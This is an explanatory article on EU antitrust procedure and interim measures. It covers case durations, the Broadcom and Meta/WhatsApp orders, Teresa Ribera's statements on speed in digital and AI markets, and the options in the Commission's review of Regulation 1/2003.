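# Teresa Ribera on faster EU antitrust procedure and interim measures in digital and AI markets

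## How does an EU antitrust case work, and why does it take years?

Teresa Ribera, a former deputy prime minister of Spain, has run competition policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive, since December 2024. Her formal title is Executive Vice-President for a Clean, Just and Competitive Transition. She argues that EU antitrust cases can end too late to save competition in digital and AI markets, and that the Commission should make more use of interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a company while the Commission investigates it.

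In Ribera's mission letter, which set her tasks as commissioner, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "Europe needs a new approach to competition policy", one more supportive of companies that are scaling up. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) found the letter equivocal because von der Leyen did not choose between vigorous enforcement and weaker enforcement to help large European firms grow. Ribera inherited the work on speed from her predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, who had begun the first full-scale overhaul of the antitrust procedural rules in over 20 years, according to Modrall, White and Paoli (2024) in *The Future of EU Merger Review under EVP Ribera*.

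### The two bans

Antitrust cases enforce two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 101 bans agreements and coordinated conduct between companies that restrict competition, such as price-fixing cartels. Such an agreement can still be lawful under the article's third paragraph, broadly if it brings benefits that consumers share. Article 102 bans abuse of dominance, meaning conduct by a company with great market power that unlawfully harms competition. Dominance itself is lawful, but abuse can include tying customers to exclusive contracts or favouring the company's own service over a rival's. Both bans apply without any prior decision, but an authority that alleges a breach has to prove it.

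The procedure comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), or Regulation 1/2003. It came into force on 1 May 2004 and replaced rules from 1962, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. The Commission brings few cases under it. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) gives a total of 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, about eleven a year.

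### From complaint to judgment

An abuse-of-dominance case often begins with a complaint from a member state or from anyone who can show a legitimate interest, typically a rival or a customer. The Commission can also start a case on its own initiative. If officials think the matter is worth pursuing, the Commission formally opens proceedings. This takes the case away from the national competition authorities, which otherwise apply the same two articles alongside the Commission, but it does not imply guilt.

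Officials gather most of their evidence by sending requests for information to the company, its competitors and its customers. They can also inspect business premises and interview people who agree to it. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The volume of material has grown enormously since 2004. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a call for evidence on changing the law, says "data inflation" has made investigations more complex and expensive.

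If the Commission still suspects a breach after this stage, it sends the company a statement of objections, which sets out its suspicions and the evidence for them. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company has been able to answer, so officials who change their theory late in a case may have to go back and put the new version to the company.

The company then exercises its rights of defence. It can see the Commission's file, apart from internal documents and other firms' confidential information. Providing this access is slow because someone has to agree with each supplier of documents on what counts as a business secret and then prepare a version without it. The European Commission described this process as inefficient, with many resources going into discussions about confidentiality. The company replies in writing and may ask for an oral hearing.

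Before it decides, the Commission consults an advisory committee of representatives from the national competition authorities, normally at 14 days' notice. It must take the "utmost account" of the committee's opinion but is not bound by it. In a prohibition decision, the Commission orders the company to end the infringement and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. Alternatively, the company may offer commitments. If the Commission makes them binding, the case ends without a finding of infringement.

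A company that loses can challenge the decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel a fine, cut it or raise it. Companies challenged about 60% of prohibition decisions and fewer than 12% of commitment decisions, according to a study that Deloitte and Spark Legal & Policy Consulting prepared for the European Commission (2024) as part of its evaluation of Regulation 1/2003.

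### How long it takes

*The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts the average investigation at five years, but the only durations in its footnotes are for cartels, which fall under Article 101. The Deloitte study has figures for both Articles 101 and 102. It covers Commission decisions from May 2004 to December 2022 and measures the time from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came earlier, to the decision.

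| Type of decision | Average length in years |
|---|---|
| All decisions under Articles 101 and 102 | 4.54 |
| All decisions under Article 102 | 4.67 |
| Commitments under Article 102 | 3.95 |
| Prohibitions under Article 102 | 5.59 |
| Prohibitions under either article after a formal complaint | 6.76 |

Five years is a reasonable rough figure for the whole caseload, but it is too low for an abuse case that the company fights to the end. Cases that began with a formal complaint appear to be the slowest, with half of the prohibition decisions taking more than 7.22 years. However, the study included only 17 such decisions, and it measured from the day the complaint arrived, so the figure includes any time before officials took up the matter. None of the figures includes appeals.

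Google Shopping is the usual example of delay. The law firm Hammarskiöld traces the case to 2009, when the price-comparison site Foundem alleged that Google was demoting competitors' offers in its search results. The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The Commission and Google then spent several years negotiating commitments that would have closed the case, but the effort failed because third parties objected.

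On 27 June 2017, the Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. The General Court largely upheld the decision on 10 November 2021 (both dates are from IRPA's *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking*). Google's last appeal failed on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024), almost 14 years after the Commission opened the case.

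More than half of those 14 years passed in court, but an appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, and Google said in 2024 that it had already changed its service to comply. For a rival like Foundem, the expensive period was before June 2017, when no order was in force, and interim measures are meant to cover that period.

### The test for interim measures

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to order interim measures on two conditions. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that a breach looks likely on a first examination. The case must also be urgent because competition is at risk of serious and irreparable damage. The order must last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

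The European Union's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), a note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains how the courts have read these words. The bar for the prima facie finding is fairly low, since serious doubts about whether the conduct is legal can be enough. The Commission does not have to show that an infringement is more likely than not. Damage is irreparable if the Commission's final decision could no longer remedy it. This can happen, for example, when a market tips, meaning that it settles on one dominant firm and rivals can no longer catch up. The Commission need not prove that such damage is certain, but a purely hypothetical risk is not enough.

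The damage must also be to competition. Before 2004 the Commission could act to save an individual company from serious harm, but under Article 8 such harm is neither necessary nor sufficient. Complainants have no right to request interim measures, since the Commission acts only on its own initiative. The order must also be proportionate, so the Commission has to weigh the danger to competition against the burden on the company, and it cannot impose anything that would go beyond what a final decision could impose.

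Practitioners tend to find the test harder to meet than this account suggests, mainly because of the damage the Commission must show. Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* points out that a rival's financial losses do not qualify unless, for example, its survival is at stake. A Law360 article on a study of EU antitrust remedies reports that many see the standard of proof for serious and irreparable harm as too high. The Commission's 2025 call for evidence was more guarded, mentioning only "a perception" that the legal test is an obstacle. The difficulty seems real, though, because officials must predict how a market will develop over several years, and must do so before they have finished studying it.

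### Why an urgent order is slow

The procedure is a separate obstacle to interim measures. Regulation 1/2003 gives a company facing them the same right to be heard as a company facing a final prohibition, so the Commission must open proceedings, issue a statement of objections, give access to the file, wait for a written reply, hold a hearing if the company wants one and consult the advisory committee. It can cut the company's time limits to as little as a week in exceptionally urgent cases, and the advisory committee can meet after seven days instead of 14. But the Commission cannot skip any of these steps, and it has concluded that the present procedure rules out interim measures in cases of "extreme" urgency. Changes to both the test and the procedure are now under discussion.

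The requirements for an interim order are heavy because it can force a company to rewrite its contracts or deal with its rivals before anyone has established that it broke the law. Jones Day reported critics' worry that such orders are difficult to reverse, which matters if the Commission later drops the case or loses it in court. If the conduct was in fact good for competition, the order will have harmed competition by restricting it.

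Interim measures are unattractive to officials, who must do much of the work of a full case, issue a second decision that the company can challenge in court, and still finish the main investigation.

### IMS Health and Broadcom

The power is older than Article 8. The Court of Justice recognised it in *Camera Care* in 1980, although no legislation mentioned it, and the Commission then ordered interim measures in eight cases before Regulation 1/2003. In the last of these, in July 2001, it ordered IMS Health to grant a licence relating to pharmaceutical data, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. IMS Health had the order suspended in court, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

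The Commission issued no further order for 18 years. Jones Day blamed the high threshold that the General Court set in IMS Health, but the EU's own note cites the same litigation as authority for a light burden on the prima facie finding. Other factors probably deterred the Commission too. *Diagnosing the Decline of Interim Measures in EU Competition Law*, a 2026 article in *World Competition*, attributes the decline to procedural delay and institutional risk aversion as well as strict standards of evidence. Policy also played a part, because in the early years of Regulation 1/2003 the Commission considered national courts usually better placed to give urgent relief.

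The Commission ordered interim measures again on 16 October 2019. It told Broadcom, which Agence Europe described as the world's leading supplier of chipsets for TV set-top boxes and modems, to stop applying terms that pushed six main customers to buy exclusively, or almost exclusively, from it. Margrethe Vestager explained the urgency by pointing to the many tenders that telecom and cable companies were about to launch. The Commission feared that rivals shut out of that business would leave the market or become marginal, and that economies of scale would then make Broadcom's lead very hard to reverse. In its view, a case can be urgent when harm builds up over the months and years of a full investigation, so it did not claim that the damage was imminent. This reading matters a good deal for digital markets.

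According to the timetable in the European Union's note, a preliminary investigation of Broadcom began in 2018. On 26 June 2019 the Commission opened proceedings and issued the statement of objections. Broadcom replied on 23 July, the hearing took place on 20 August, the advisory committee met on 7 October, and the Commission issued its order on 16 October. Sixteen weeks from objections to order is very fast compared with the average of 5.59 years for an Article 102 prohibition, but that excludes the preliminary investigation, and sixteen weeks can still be a long time for a small company that has lost access to its customers.

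The order could have lasted up to three years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But in October 2020, about a year after the order became binding, the Commission accepted Broadcom's commitments to change its contracts and closed the case. The Commission therefore never had to prove in full the abuse it had found at first sight.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, avoids much of this work by setting the rules in advance. The European Commission says traditional enforcement could sometimes come late in fast-moving digital markets. Under the DMA, it designates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, which must then follow a fixed list of duties. One duty forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services above those of rivals, which is close to what the Commission spent years proving in Google Shopping. In a DMA case, the Commission has to show that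 the gatekeeper failed to comply, but does not have to define a market or demonstrate harm to competition. It aims to decide within 12 months of opening proceedings. Article 24 of the DMA also lets it order interim measures. Like Article 8, this requires a prima facie finding and a risk of serious and irreparable damage, but the damage must be to the gatekeeper's business users or end users rather than to competition. The gatekeeper still has a right to be heard first. Conduct outside the DMA's list of services and duties needs an ordinary antitrust case, and the Commission used Article 8 in June 2026 to order Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp.

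## What does Ribera say about speed and interim measures?

When Ribera first set out her plans for competition policy in autumn 2024, she promised faster antitrust cases but did not mention interim measures. In June 2026, she told reporters that the Commission had just used interim measures and would do so again.

### From faster cases to interim measures

The European Parliament questions every nominee before it votes on a new Commission. Ribera's written answers are in the *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*. Crofts (2024) reported on them for the regulatory news service MLex on 22 October 2024, in *Ribera promises EU merger review 'evolution' and faster enforcement*. Ribera wrote that the EU could not afford "unduly long antitrust investigations" that let companies go on profiting from anticompetitive practices. She proposed to consider "a possible update of the procedural rules",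 drawing on the Commission's evaluation of Regulation 1/2003. In the same passage, she also called for quicker approval of State aid (public subsidies to companies) for the energy transition.

She said much the same in person on 12 November, when she spoke of "a strong demand to simplify and speed up our competition enforcement processes" and said the antitrust procedural framework could evolve (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Teresa Ribera Rodríguez*, transcript, 2024). Interim measures did not come up, and members spent much of the evening on the floods in Valencia and energy policy.

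Ribera gave her first speech as competition commissioner on 9 December 2024, at a conference held by the economics consultancy CRA. In the *Speech by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera in the Annual CRA Brussels Conference* (2024), she warned that an enforcement decision "loses its impact" if it comes after the market has shifted. She proposed concentrating on the cases that matter most for competition and simplifying the Commission's processes. She added that "being faster doesn't mean being reckless" and ruled out gaining speed at the expense of quality or the rights of defence. These proposals might shorten a case, but they would not help a rival while the case was running.

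The Commission launched its review of the procedural rules in July 2025. When Ribera returned to the CRA conference on 9 December 2025, she was more concerned with political pressure. She said it was her duty to enforce competition law "even in times of weaponisation of trade", according to the European Commission's *Newsroom*. CRA (2025) summarised the speech as a call to adapt competition tools to fast-moving markets and secure fair competition in AI, again without mentioning interim measures.

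Ribera endorsed interim measures on 27 March 2026 at the American Bar Association's antitrust meeting in Washington. Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *Ribera defends EU DMA against bias, user experience criticism*, reported her view that these measures suit fast-moving digital markets. By then the Commission was considering them against Meta. On 2 June, Crofts (2026), in *Interim curbs on corporate conduct are 'increasingly important,' EU's Ribera says*, reported that Ribera also thought they might often be needed to protect markets from harm.

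A week later she announced the order against Meta. In her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), she acknowledged that the Commission did not often use these powers and had last used them in 2019, in the Broadcom case. She added that "this will be the case again if similar circumstances arise". On 17 June, at the European Competition Forum in Brussels, she cited interim measures and the DMA as examples of tools used "smartly and effectively", according to ION Analytics' *European bank tie-ups 'urgently needed' as EC acknowledges scale imperative*.

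Ribera also changed her account of the harm caused by delay. In October 2024, her concern was that offenders kept their gains in the meantime, which a fine can at least partly correct. In June 2026, she was concerned about harm to competition that "could be almost impossible to repair", which is close to the legal test in Article 8. The Meta case was probably a major reason for this change, since her first reported praise for interim measures came when the Commission was already considering them in that case.

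It is less clear how often Ribera expects to use interim measures. The word "often" is MLex's paraphrase, and her own quoted commitment depends on similar circumstances arising.

Ribera has since described her aims as more consistent than this. At a Fordham University conference in New York on 17 September 2026, she said that stopping big technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI" had been a key focus since her mandate began. That may be true of the Commission's casework, but in her December 2024 speech she mentioned AI only as one of several technologies that were transforming markets.

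### The argument for acting early

Ribera made her case most fully in the press remarks of 9 June. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Digital markets can tip, and the market for AI assistants may be about to.
2. Competition authorities have sometimes acted too late in digital markets.
3. Companies that dominate older digital markets can use that power to shut rivals out of AI.
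4. A fair investigation takes time.
5. Therefore, when damage can happen quickly and rivals may have to leave the market, the Commission should protect the status quo while it investigates.

Ribera said that without the order, the market might have tipped before the investigation ended, "as we saw in digital markets in the past". She did not name a market or explain why the market for AI assistants would tip too. Tipping is most likely where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, or where the leader collects data that rivals cannot get. Ribera instead cited the pace of change, saying that AI markets were "developing exceptionally fast" and that assistants were expected to become an important way for consumers to reach AI. In December 2024, however, she had observed that businesses could now change strategy in weeks. That makes pace ambiguous evidence of tipping, because a leader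 in such a market may be overtaken as easily as it becomes entrenched.

Ribera was careful about past failures, saying that slow action by competition authorities "in some cases might have meant" that dominant companies became too entrenched for anyone to challenge. At Fordham, she said traditional enforcement "could sometimes come late". She gave no example on 9 June. Google Shopping is the obvious candidate, but the length of that case does not show that a quicker decision would have saved Google's rivals. Ribera can also point to the DMA, which the EU adopted partly because it accepted this diagnosis, but that political judgement does not measure how much competition was lost because decisions came late.

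Ribera's claim about carrying old dominance into AI is the best supported, because she had a concrete example. Meta had allowed rival AI assistants on WhatsApp and then closed the service to all of them except its own. Even so, she said only that Meta "seems" to expect to gain from this and called WhatsApp's dominance "likely", which is normal caution before a final decision.

At the European Competition Forum, Ribera made a much broader claim than a single case can support. She asserted that economic, technological and informational power was gathering "in the very same few hands" and that AI was accelerating the trend, according to MLex (2026). ChatGPT, one of the assistants she named as a rival to Meta's, fits this claim poorly because it reached a mass audience without growing out of an older dominant platform.

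Ribera's least controversial point is about procedure. She said investigations can take time because the EU's system "respects the rule of law and rights of defence", and Regulation 1/2003 does guarantee those rights. But they explain only part of the delay, and the Commission could cut some of the rest, such as the time its officials spend on disputes over confidentiality, without making cases less fair. If Ribera delivers the faster procedure she promised in 2024, there should be somewhat less need for interim measures. Her argument works only if the Commission can issue an interim order much faster than a final decision, as it did with Broadcom.

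Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if wrongly restraining a company, for up to three years in Meta's case, does less harm than wrongly leaving it alone. Ribera said the Commission makes sure that interim measures are necessary and do not impose "a disproportionate burden", but she did not compare the harm from the two mistakes.

"The status quo" is also somewhat ambiguous. By 9 June, rivals had either no access to WhatsApp or access at a price that Ribera considered prohibitive. She wanted to protect the situation before Meta changed its policy in January, and she could call the burden light because Meta only had to return to its own earlier practice. The argument is therefore strongest when a dominant company withdraws something it used to offer. It helps much less with conduct that has gone on for years, or with a new AI product that was never open to rivals,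 because the Commission would then have to design new terms of access.

### How antitrust and the DMA fit together

Ribera wrote in October 2024 that antitrust and the DMA should go "hand in hand" so that European technology start-ups "have a real shot at success". At the hearing, she called the DMA "complementary to the continued enforcement of competition rules".

Her plans for the DMA were more specific than her plans for antitrust. She wanted to open up closed systems in mobile phones, search and online marketplaces, give consumers alternatives to the terms that gatekeepers impose, and let people control the data they generate. She said she would use fines where appropriate.

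By March 2026 she was putting more weight on cooperation. Hirst and Crofts reported that she told the Washington meeting the DMA allowed an early "regulatory dialogue" about compliance. She praised its specification procedures, in which the Commission sets out in detail how a gatekeeper can comply. The Commission had used one for access to Apple's iOS and had another under way for Google. The goal, she said, was "compliance, not fining people". She warned that the approach depended on "sincere engagement" by the companies and would not work if they tried to get round the rules permanently.

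At Fordham, Ribera described antitrust as the EU's long-standing "first line of defence" and said the EU has "ex-ante rules", which apply in advance, because antitrust enforcement had come late to digital markets. Three months earlier, she had offered interim measures as an answer to the same problem. The two are compatible because interim measures can reach harmful conduct outside the DMA's list of duties. This division follows from the two laws, though, and Ribera has spent more time calling them complementary than explaining where one should stop and the other begin.

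Benoît Coeuré, the head of France's competition authority, said he did not "know anyone in Europe who can explain" how digital laws such as the DMA and the Data Act interact, and he warned against adding more laws. Interim measures add no new rules, but they do not make a gatekeeper's position easier to predict either, because a gatekeeper that complies with the DMA can still face an urgent antitrust order.

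### The charge of bias against American companies

MLex noted that, since taking office, Ribera has sanctioned or otherwise intervened against companies such as Apple, Meta and Google. US officials complain that EU digital regulation singles out American companies, and they have threatened to retaliate against the EU and European companies if the Commission penalises American technology firms. Ribera has also had to answer the suggestion that the regulation is a disguised trade barrier.

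Ribera at first took a gentle tone toward the United States. At her hearing in 2024, a week after Donald Trump's election victory, she called the country "a very relevant ally". In Washington in April 2025, she was cautious and conciliatory, according to PYMNTS's *EU's Teresa Ribera Looks to Thread the Trans-Atlantic Needle on the DMA* (2025). She spoke of making room for new European companies without driving away established American ones.

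By the end of that year she was on the defensive. ION Analytics' *European champions, innovation, sovereignty debates mark 'complicated' 2025* (2025), based on an interview with her, described heavy attacks from outside and inside the EU. In March 2026 she denied that the DMA had anything to do with trade, non-tariff barriers or "any political intention".

Ribera told reporters on 9 June that EU rules "do not care about nationality" and that half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case were American AI companies. Companies from outside Europe could also use the access that the order restored. This is a good answer to the claim that the order was protectionist, because American companies had asked the Commission to act and stood to gain when it did. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about whom the EU investigates, where a better reply is probably that most of the largest digital platforms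 are American, so rules aimed at them will mostly affect American companies.

Some of Ribera's other statements make her position harder to defend. In the same remarks she said that keeping AI markets open was essential to Europe's "strategic autonomy", and she hoped that many of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups would benefit. Shortly before she spoke on 17 June, the US government had ordered the American developer Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Mythos model on national-security grounds. She said the episode showed that "technological dependencies can quickly become strategic vulnerabilities".

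A neutral rule can serve a European interest without contradiction, but critics in Washington can easily quote the language of sovereignty against the claim of neutrality. Ribera had separated the two more clearly in Berlin in March 2026, when she asked for a "principled" competition policy and said that parliaments "decide on political priorities and trade-offs". According to the European Commission, she said at the June forum that the debate was "not just about legal tests or market definitions". But the legal test still decides whether the Commission can impose interim measures. Article 8 does not mention sovereignty, so the Commission cannot justify an order against an American company on that ground.

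## What would the review of Regulation 1/2003 change, and who supports or opposes it?

The European Commission began evaluating Regulation 1/2003 in March 2022 and reported in September 2024 that the law had largely worked but that parts of the procedure had become inefficient. Under Ribera, the Commission consulted on possible changes from 10 July to 2 October 2025 and discussed them with interested parties at a workshop on 15 December.

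The European Commission's *Commission work programme* (2025) scheduled a legislative proposal for the third quarter of 2026, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb repeated that date in *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. The Commission appears to have missed it, and there was no public sign of a proposal by early December 2026. The best guide to the reform is therefore still the consultation document of July 2025, in which the Commission called its options "only preliminary".

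The revision would have the same legal basis as Regulation 1/2003, Article 103 TFEU, under which the Council, made up of national ministers, adopts the law on a proposal from the Commission. The Council must consult the European Parliament but need not follow its opinion. In a presentation to member states in November 2025, the Commission allowed until the second quarter of 2027 for that consultation and expected the Council to adopt the law in 2027 or 2028. A late proposal would probably delay both steps. Ribera will therefore have to work with the present rules for at least half of her five-year term, as she did in the Meta case.

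### The options

The European Commission asked about eight changes that could affect how quickly it acts.

| Subject | Present rule | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Test for interim measures | Prima facie infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition | A different test, with no wording suggested |
| Procedure for interim measures | Much the same steps as for a final prohibition | Lighter requirements, to allow faster orders |
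| Commitments | No deadline for the company's offer | A deadline for binding offers |
| Access to the file | The company sees non-confidential versions of the documents | A few outside advisers see the confidential versions; the company sees only non-confidential versions of documents mentioned in the statement of objections, or normally none |
| Complaints | A formal complainant has a right to a decision if the Commission rejects the complaint | No such right; equal rights for complainants and other interested third parties |
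| Preserving evidence | Duties that follow from case law | A separate power to order companies to preserve digital and physical information |
| Inspections | A power linked to entering premises and vehicles | A power over all business records, wherever the company stores them |
| Interviews | Voluntary | A power to summon people and question them |

The Commission did not estimate how much time any of these changes would save. It promised an impact assessment by the third quarter of 2026, when the proposal is also due. Most of the options could shorten a full case, but only the two on interim measures are meant to protect rivals while a case is running.

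One suggestion from respondents to the consultation was to replace the current test for interim measures, "serious and irreparable harm to competition", with serious and immediate harm, or significant damage to consumers or markets, according to *A new pitch for EU Antitrust*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis of the Commission's summary of the replies. This would be a large change because the Commission would no longer have to predict that a final decision would come too late to repair the damage, and it could act directly on harm to consumers.

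Another idea was to replace the requirement for a prima facie finding of infringement with "reasonable suspicion". That might matter less than it seems, because the bar for a prima facie finding is already fairly low.

### What national authorities do

Member states offer some evidence on whether easier rules lead to more orders. The EU's 2019 ECN+ directive requires every national competition authority to be able to order interim measures, but lets member states set an easier test than the EU's. The consumer organisation BEUC counts 15 authorities with the same test as the Commission and 12 with an easier one, as does *the legal framework for and the use of interim measures* (European Commission, 2024).

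The easier tests differ a good deal. In Poland, Portugal and Slovenia, harm need only be difficult to repair. Denmark requires serious harm, even if it is repairable. The French authority can act to protect the economy in general, a sector, consumers or the company that complained. In Austria, prima facie evidence of an infringement is enough by itself.

National authorities ordered interim measures 95 times between May 2004 and June 2024, about five times a year, with no upward or downward trend. The Commission ordered them once in that period, against Broadcom. France accounted for 20 of the national orders, Belgium for 18 and Italy for 14, while 11 authorities issued none.

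The Commission also identified 16 authorities with a lighter procedure for interim measures than for a full case. The breakdown below groups the Commission's figures by test and by procedure.

| Group of authorities | Number | Orders | Orders per authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test than the EU's | 12 | 55 | 4.6 |
| Same test as the EU's | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Lighter procedure than in a full case | 16 | 83 | 5.2 |
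| No lighter procedure | 11 | 12 | 1.1 |

The number of interim measures an authority orders is more strongly associated with its procedure than with its legal test. Without France and Belgium, authorities with an easier test averaged only 1.7 orders, fewer than those with the EU test. Authorities with a lighter procedure still averaged 3.2, about three times as many as the rest. Italy, for example, issued 14 orders despite having the EU's strict test.

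These figures are only suggestive, because they match 20 years of orders with the rules in force in 2024. Germany eased its test only when it implemented the ECN+ directive, and the Netherlands and Ireland had no power to order interim measures until 2021 and 2022 respectively. The figures also include orders based on national competition law alone, which make up about a third of the total.

Easier rules do not guarantee more orders either. Denmark, Germany and Lithuania have an easier test and a lighter procedure, but none issued an order in those 20 years. The Commission concluded that using interim measures also appears to be "a strategic choice".

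### Wrongful orders and late ones

An authority that considers interim measures can make two mistakes. It can restrain a company that later turns out to have acted lawfully, or it can leave unlawful conduct alone until the damage is done. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the conduct is unlawful, *H* is the harm an order would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the order if it is not. The order does more good than harm on average when:

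*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a wrongful order and a late one would do equal harm, the authority should act once a breach is more likely than not. If a wrongful order would do only a quarter as much harm, the authority should act once the probability of a breach exceeds 20%. The conditions in the present law correspond roughly to the terms of this calculation. The prima facie finding concerns the probability of a breach (*p*), the requirement of serious and irreparable damage keeps the harm from delay (*H*) high, and the duty to act proportionately limits the harm from a wrongful order (*C*).

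The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to legal policy, argued in its consultation reply that *C* is easy to underestimate. A company forced to share an input or redesign a product may be unable to undo the change if it wins its case, and other companies may avoid similar conduct that would have benefited consumers. ICLE cited the IMS Health litigation, in which the president of the Court of Justice worried that the effects of a forced licence "would be very difficult, if not impossible, later to reverse".

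ICLE also argued that fast-moving digital markets call for more caution, because intense competition between platforms can look like an attempt to shut rivals out, and an authority that acts early is more likely to misjudge it. The EU courts have developed demanding tests for deciding when a dominant company must deal with its rivals, and ICLE fears that making interim measures easy to impose would let the Commission bypass those tests.

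BEUC, in *Bringing antitrust enforcement to the next level* (2025), drew the opposite conclusion from the speed of digital markets. It argued that companies change their practices quickly while antitrust investigations take years, and asked the EU to revise Article 8 so that the Commission would use interim measures more. Both arguments can be right, because a fast-moving market makes *p* harder to estimate and may also raise *H* if the market is about to tip. Neither organisation quantified the two costs.

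The record does not settle the matter. The Commission's use of Article 8 is too rare to show how often it would be wrong, and the national total of 95 leaves out orders that did not survive an appeal, so it cannot supply an error rate. The European Commission described three national cases in more detail:

- The French authority ordered Google to negotiate payment with news publishers and later closed the main case by accepting Google's commitments.
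- The Italian authority suspended terms between two broadcasters that kept others from showing certain football competitions. It later fined both companies, and its decision survived an appeal.
- The Belgian authority ordered Proximus, a telecoms company, to keep a rival it had bought running independently. Proximus then sold the rival.

None of these examples looks like a mistake, but the authorities chose them, and Italy is the only country where a court upheld a final finding against the companies.

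ICLE's point about reversibility helps in deciding what kind of order to allow. An order to keep supplying existing customers is usually easier to undo than an order to redesign a product. A new law could therefore ease the test for orders that preserve an existing arrangement and keep the current test for orders that create a new one. The consultation document did not make this distinction.

### The right to be heard first

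Respondents to the consultation objected most strongly to interim measures without a prior hearing. Hogan Lovells reported that 20 opposed them and only three, all businesses, were in favour. Opponents feared wrongful orders, damage to companies' reputations and a serious loss of rights of defence. The law firm Noerr, in *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026), also described many respondents as particularly critical of the idea.

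Far more respondents accepted a faster procedure in general. Twenty-six supported changes such as setting deadlines, limiting access to the file, shortening the procedure for cases that begin with a complaint, or no longer consulting the advisory committee. Eleven stressed the importance of keeping an oral hearing.

Some national laws offer a compromise. In extremely urgent cases, the Italian authority can order provisional measures before hearing the company, but must hear it before confirming them. Portugal's authority can postpone the hearing and access to the file until after the order. In Greece, the authority can issue a temporary order after summoning the company to a hearing, but the order expires unless the full request for interim measures goes to the decision-making body within 30 days.

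The Italian model partly addresses the objection, because the company is heard while the authority can still change its mind. The risk to reputation remains, and a mistaken order can be costly even if it lasts only a few weeks. Limiting such orders to a short, fixed period would make them easier to defend.

The changes might also save less time than their supporters expect. In the Broadcom case, the hearing came halfway through the sixteen weeks between the statement of objections and the interim measures order. Postponing it would not have shortened the preliminary investigation, because the Commission would still have needed enough evidence for a prima facie finding of infringement.

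Other authorities have kept the hearing but limited how long the procedure takes. In Belgium, the hearing normally takes place within a month and the decision follows within another month. France aims to hold the hearing within 90 days of starting the investigation, and the investigators present their views only orally. BEUC quoted the French authority's claim that in 2023, in an online advertising case, it ordered interim measures against Meta "in just six months".

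### The legal test or the Commission's own practice

According to Hogan Lovells, the published summary showed 23 respondents against changing the legal test and nine who saw merit in an easier one. The European Commission had suggested broader support in its November 2025 presentation, when it told member states that "many stakeholders" supported a change.

The count partly reflects who took part. Of the 82 organisations and individuals in the presentation, 29 were companies or business associations, 17 were law firms or lawyers' associations, and only two were consumer organisations. Another 21 were national competition authorities, whose views the published summary leaves out. Noerr put the number of respondents in that summary at 73, so fewer than half of those respondents took a recorded position on the test.

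The national authorities broadly supported the options on interim measures, though there is no published count of their answers. The European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024), based on replies from 25 authorities, also gave no numbers for each view. In a separate exercise, 13 of 14 authorities told the Commission that interim measures were useful. The other found it hard to prove both a prima facie infringement and urgency, and preferred to move quickly to a final decision.

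CCIA Europe (2025), a technology industry group, wants the Commission to keep the present test for interim measures. BEUC says the threshold has been difficult to meet in practice, and that France and Belgium, which have easier tests, use interim measures most. Those two countries also have lighter procedures, so it is unclear whether the tests or the procedures explain their greater use. Italy's record suggests that an authority can use interim measures regularly even under a strict test, and Germany's suggests that an authority has to want to use them.

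The Commission's own conduct supports this reading, since it ordered interim measures against Broadcom and Meta under the test that critics call too strict. With two orders in 22 years, the test may still deter officials from trying in other cases, but procedure and the Commission's own caution probably explain the long gaps at least as much. Changing the procedure is therefore more promising than changing the test, and it has more support.

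Some proposals would speed up cases without interim measures. According to Noerr, the Dutch competition authority has proposed that the Commission and national authorities investigate in joint teams and take a joint decision, so that they can divide the work and finish sooner.

### Other ways to shorten a case

Business groups do not oppose faster enforcement as such. In its *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce supported the aim of "effective and speedy antitrust enforcement". Support for each change depends on who would bear the burden.

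Respondents come closest to agreement on access to the file. They told the Commission that preparing non-confidential versions of documents can take thousands of hours and cost hundreds of thousands of euros in a large case. Of the 23 that meaningfully assessed the two options, 14 preferred letting the company itself see non-confidential versions of the documents mentioned in the statement of objections. Four preferred access for outside advisers only, and four rejected both options. The main worry was that outside lawyers cannot always judge what a document means without asking their client. The more popular option reduces that problem but does not remove it, because the Commission may not have mentioned a document that helps the company.

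A deadline for commitments is more contentious. In the version that respondents discussed, the Commission would open the case with a detailed decision, and the company would then have a fixed time to make a binding offer. Supporters expected shorter and more predictable cases. Critics said the company might not yet understand the Commission's concerns, and ICLE warned that companies under time pressure could promise more than is needed to address the harm. A deadline for the offer would also do little to shorten the negotiations that follow, which took years in Google Shopping.

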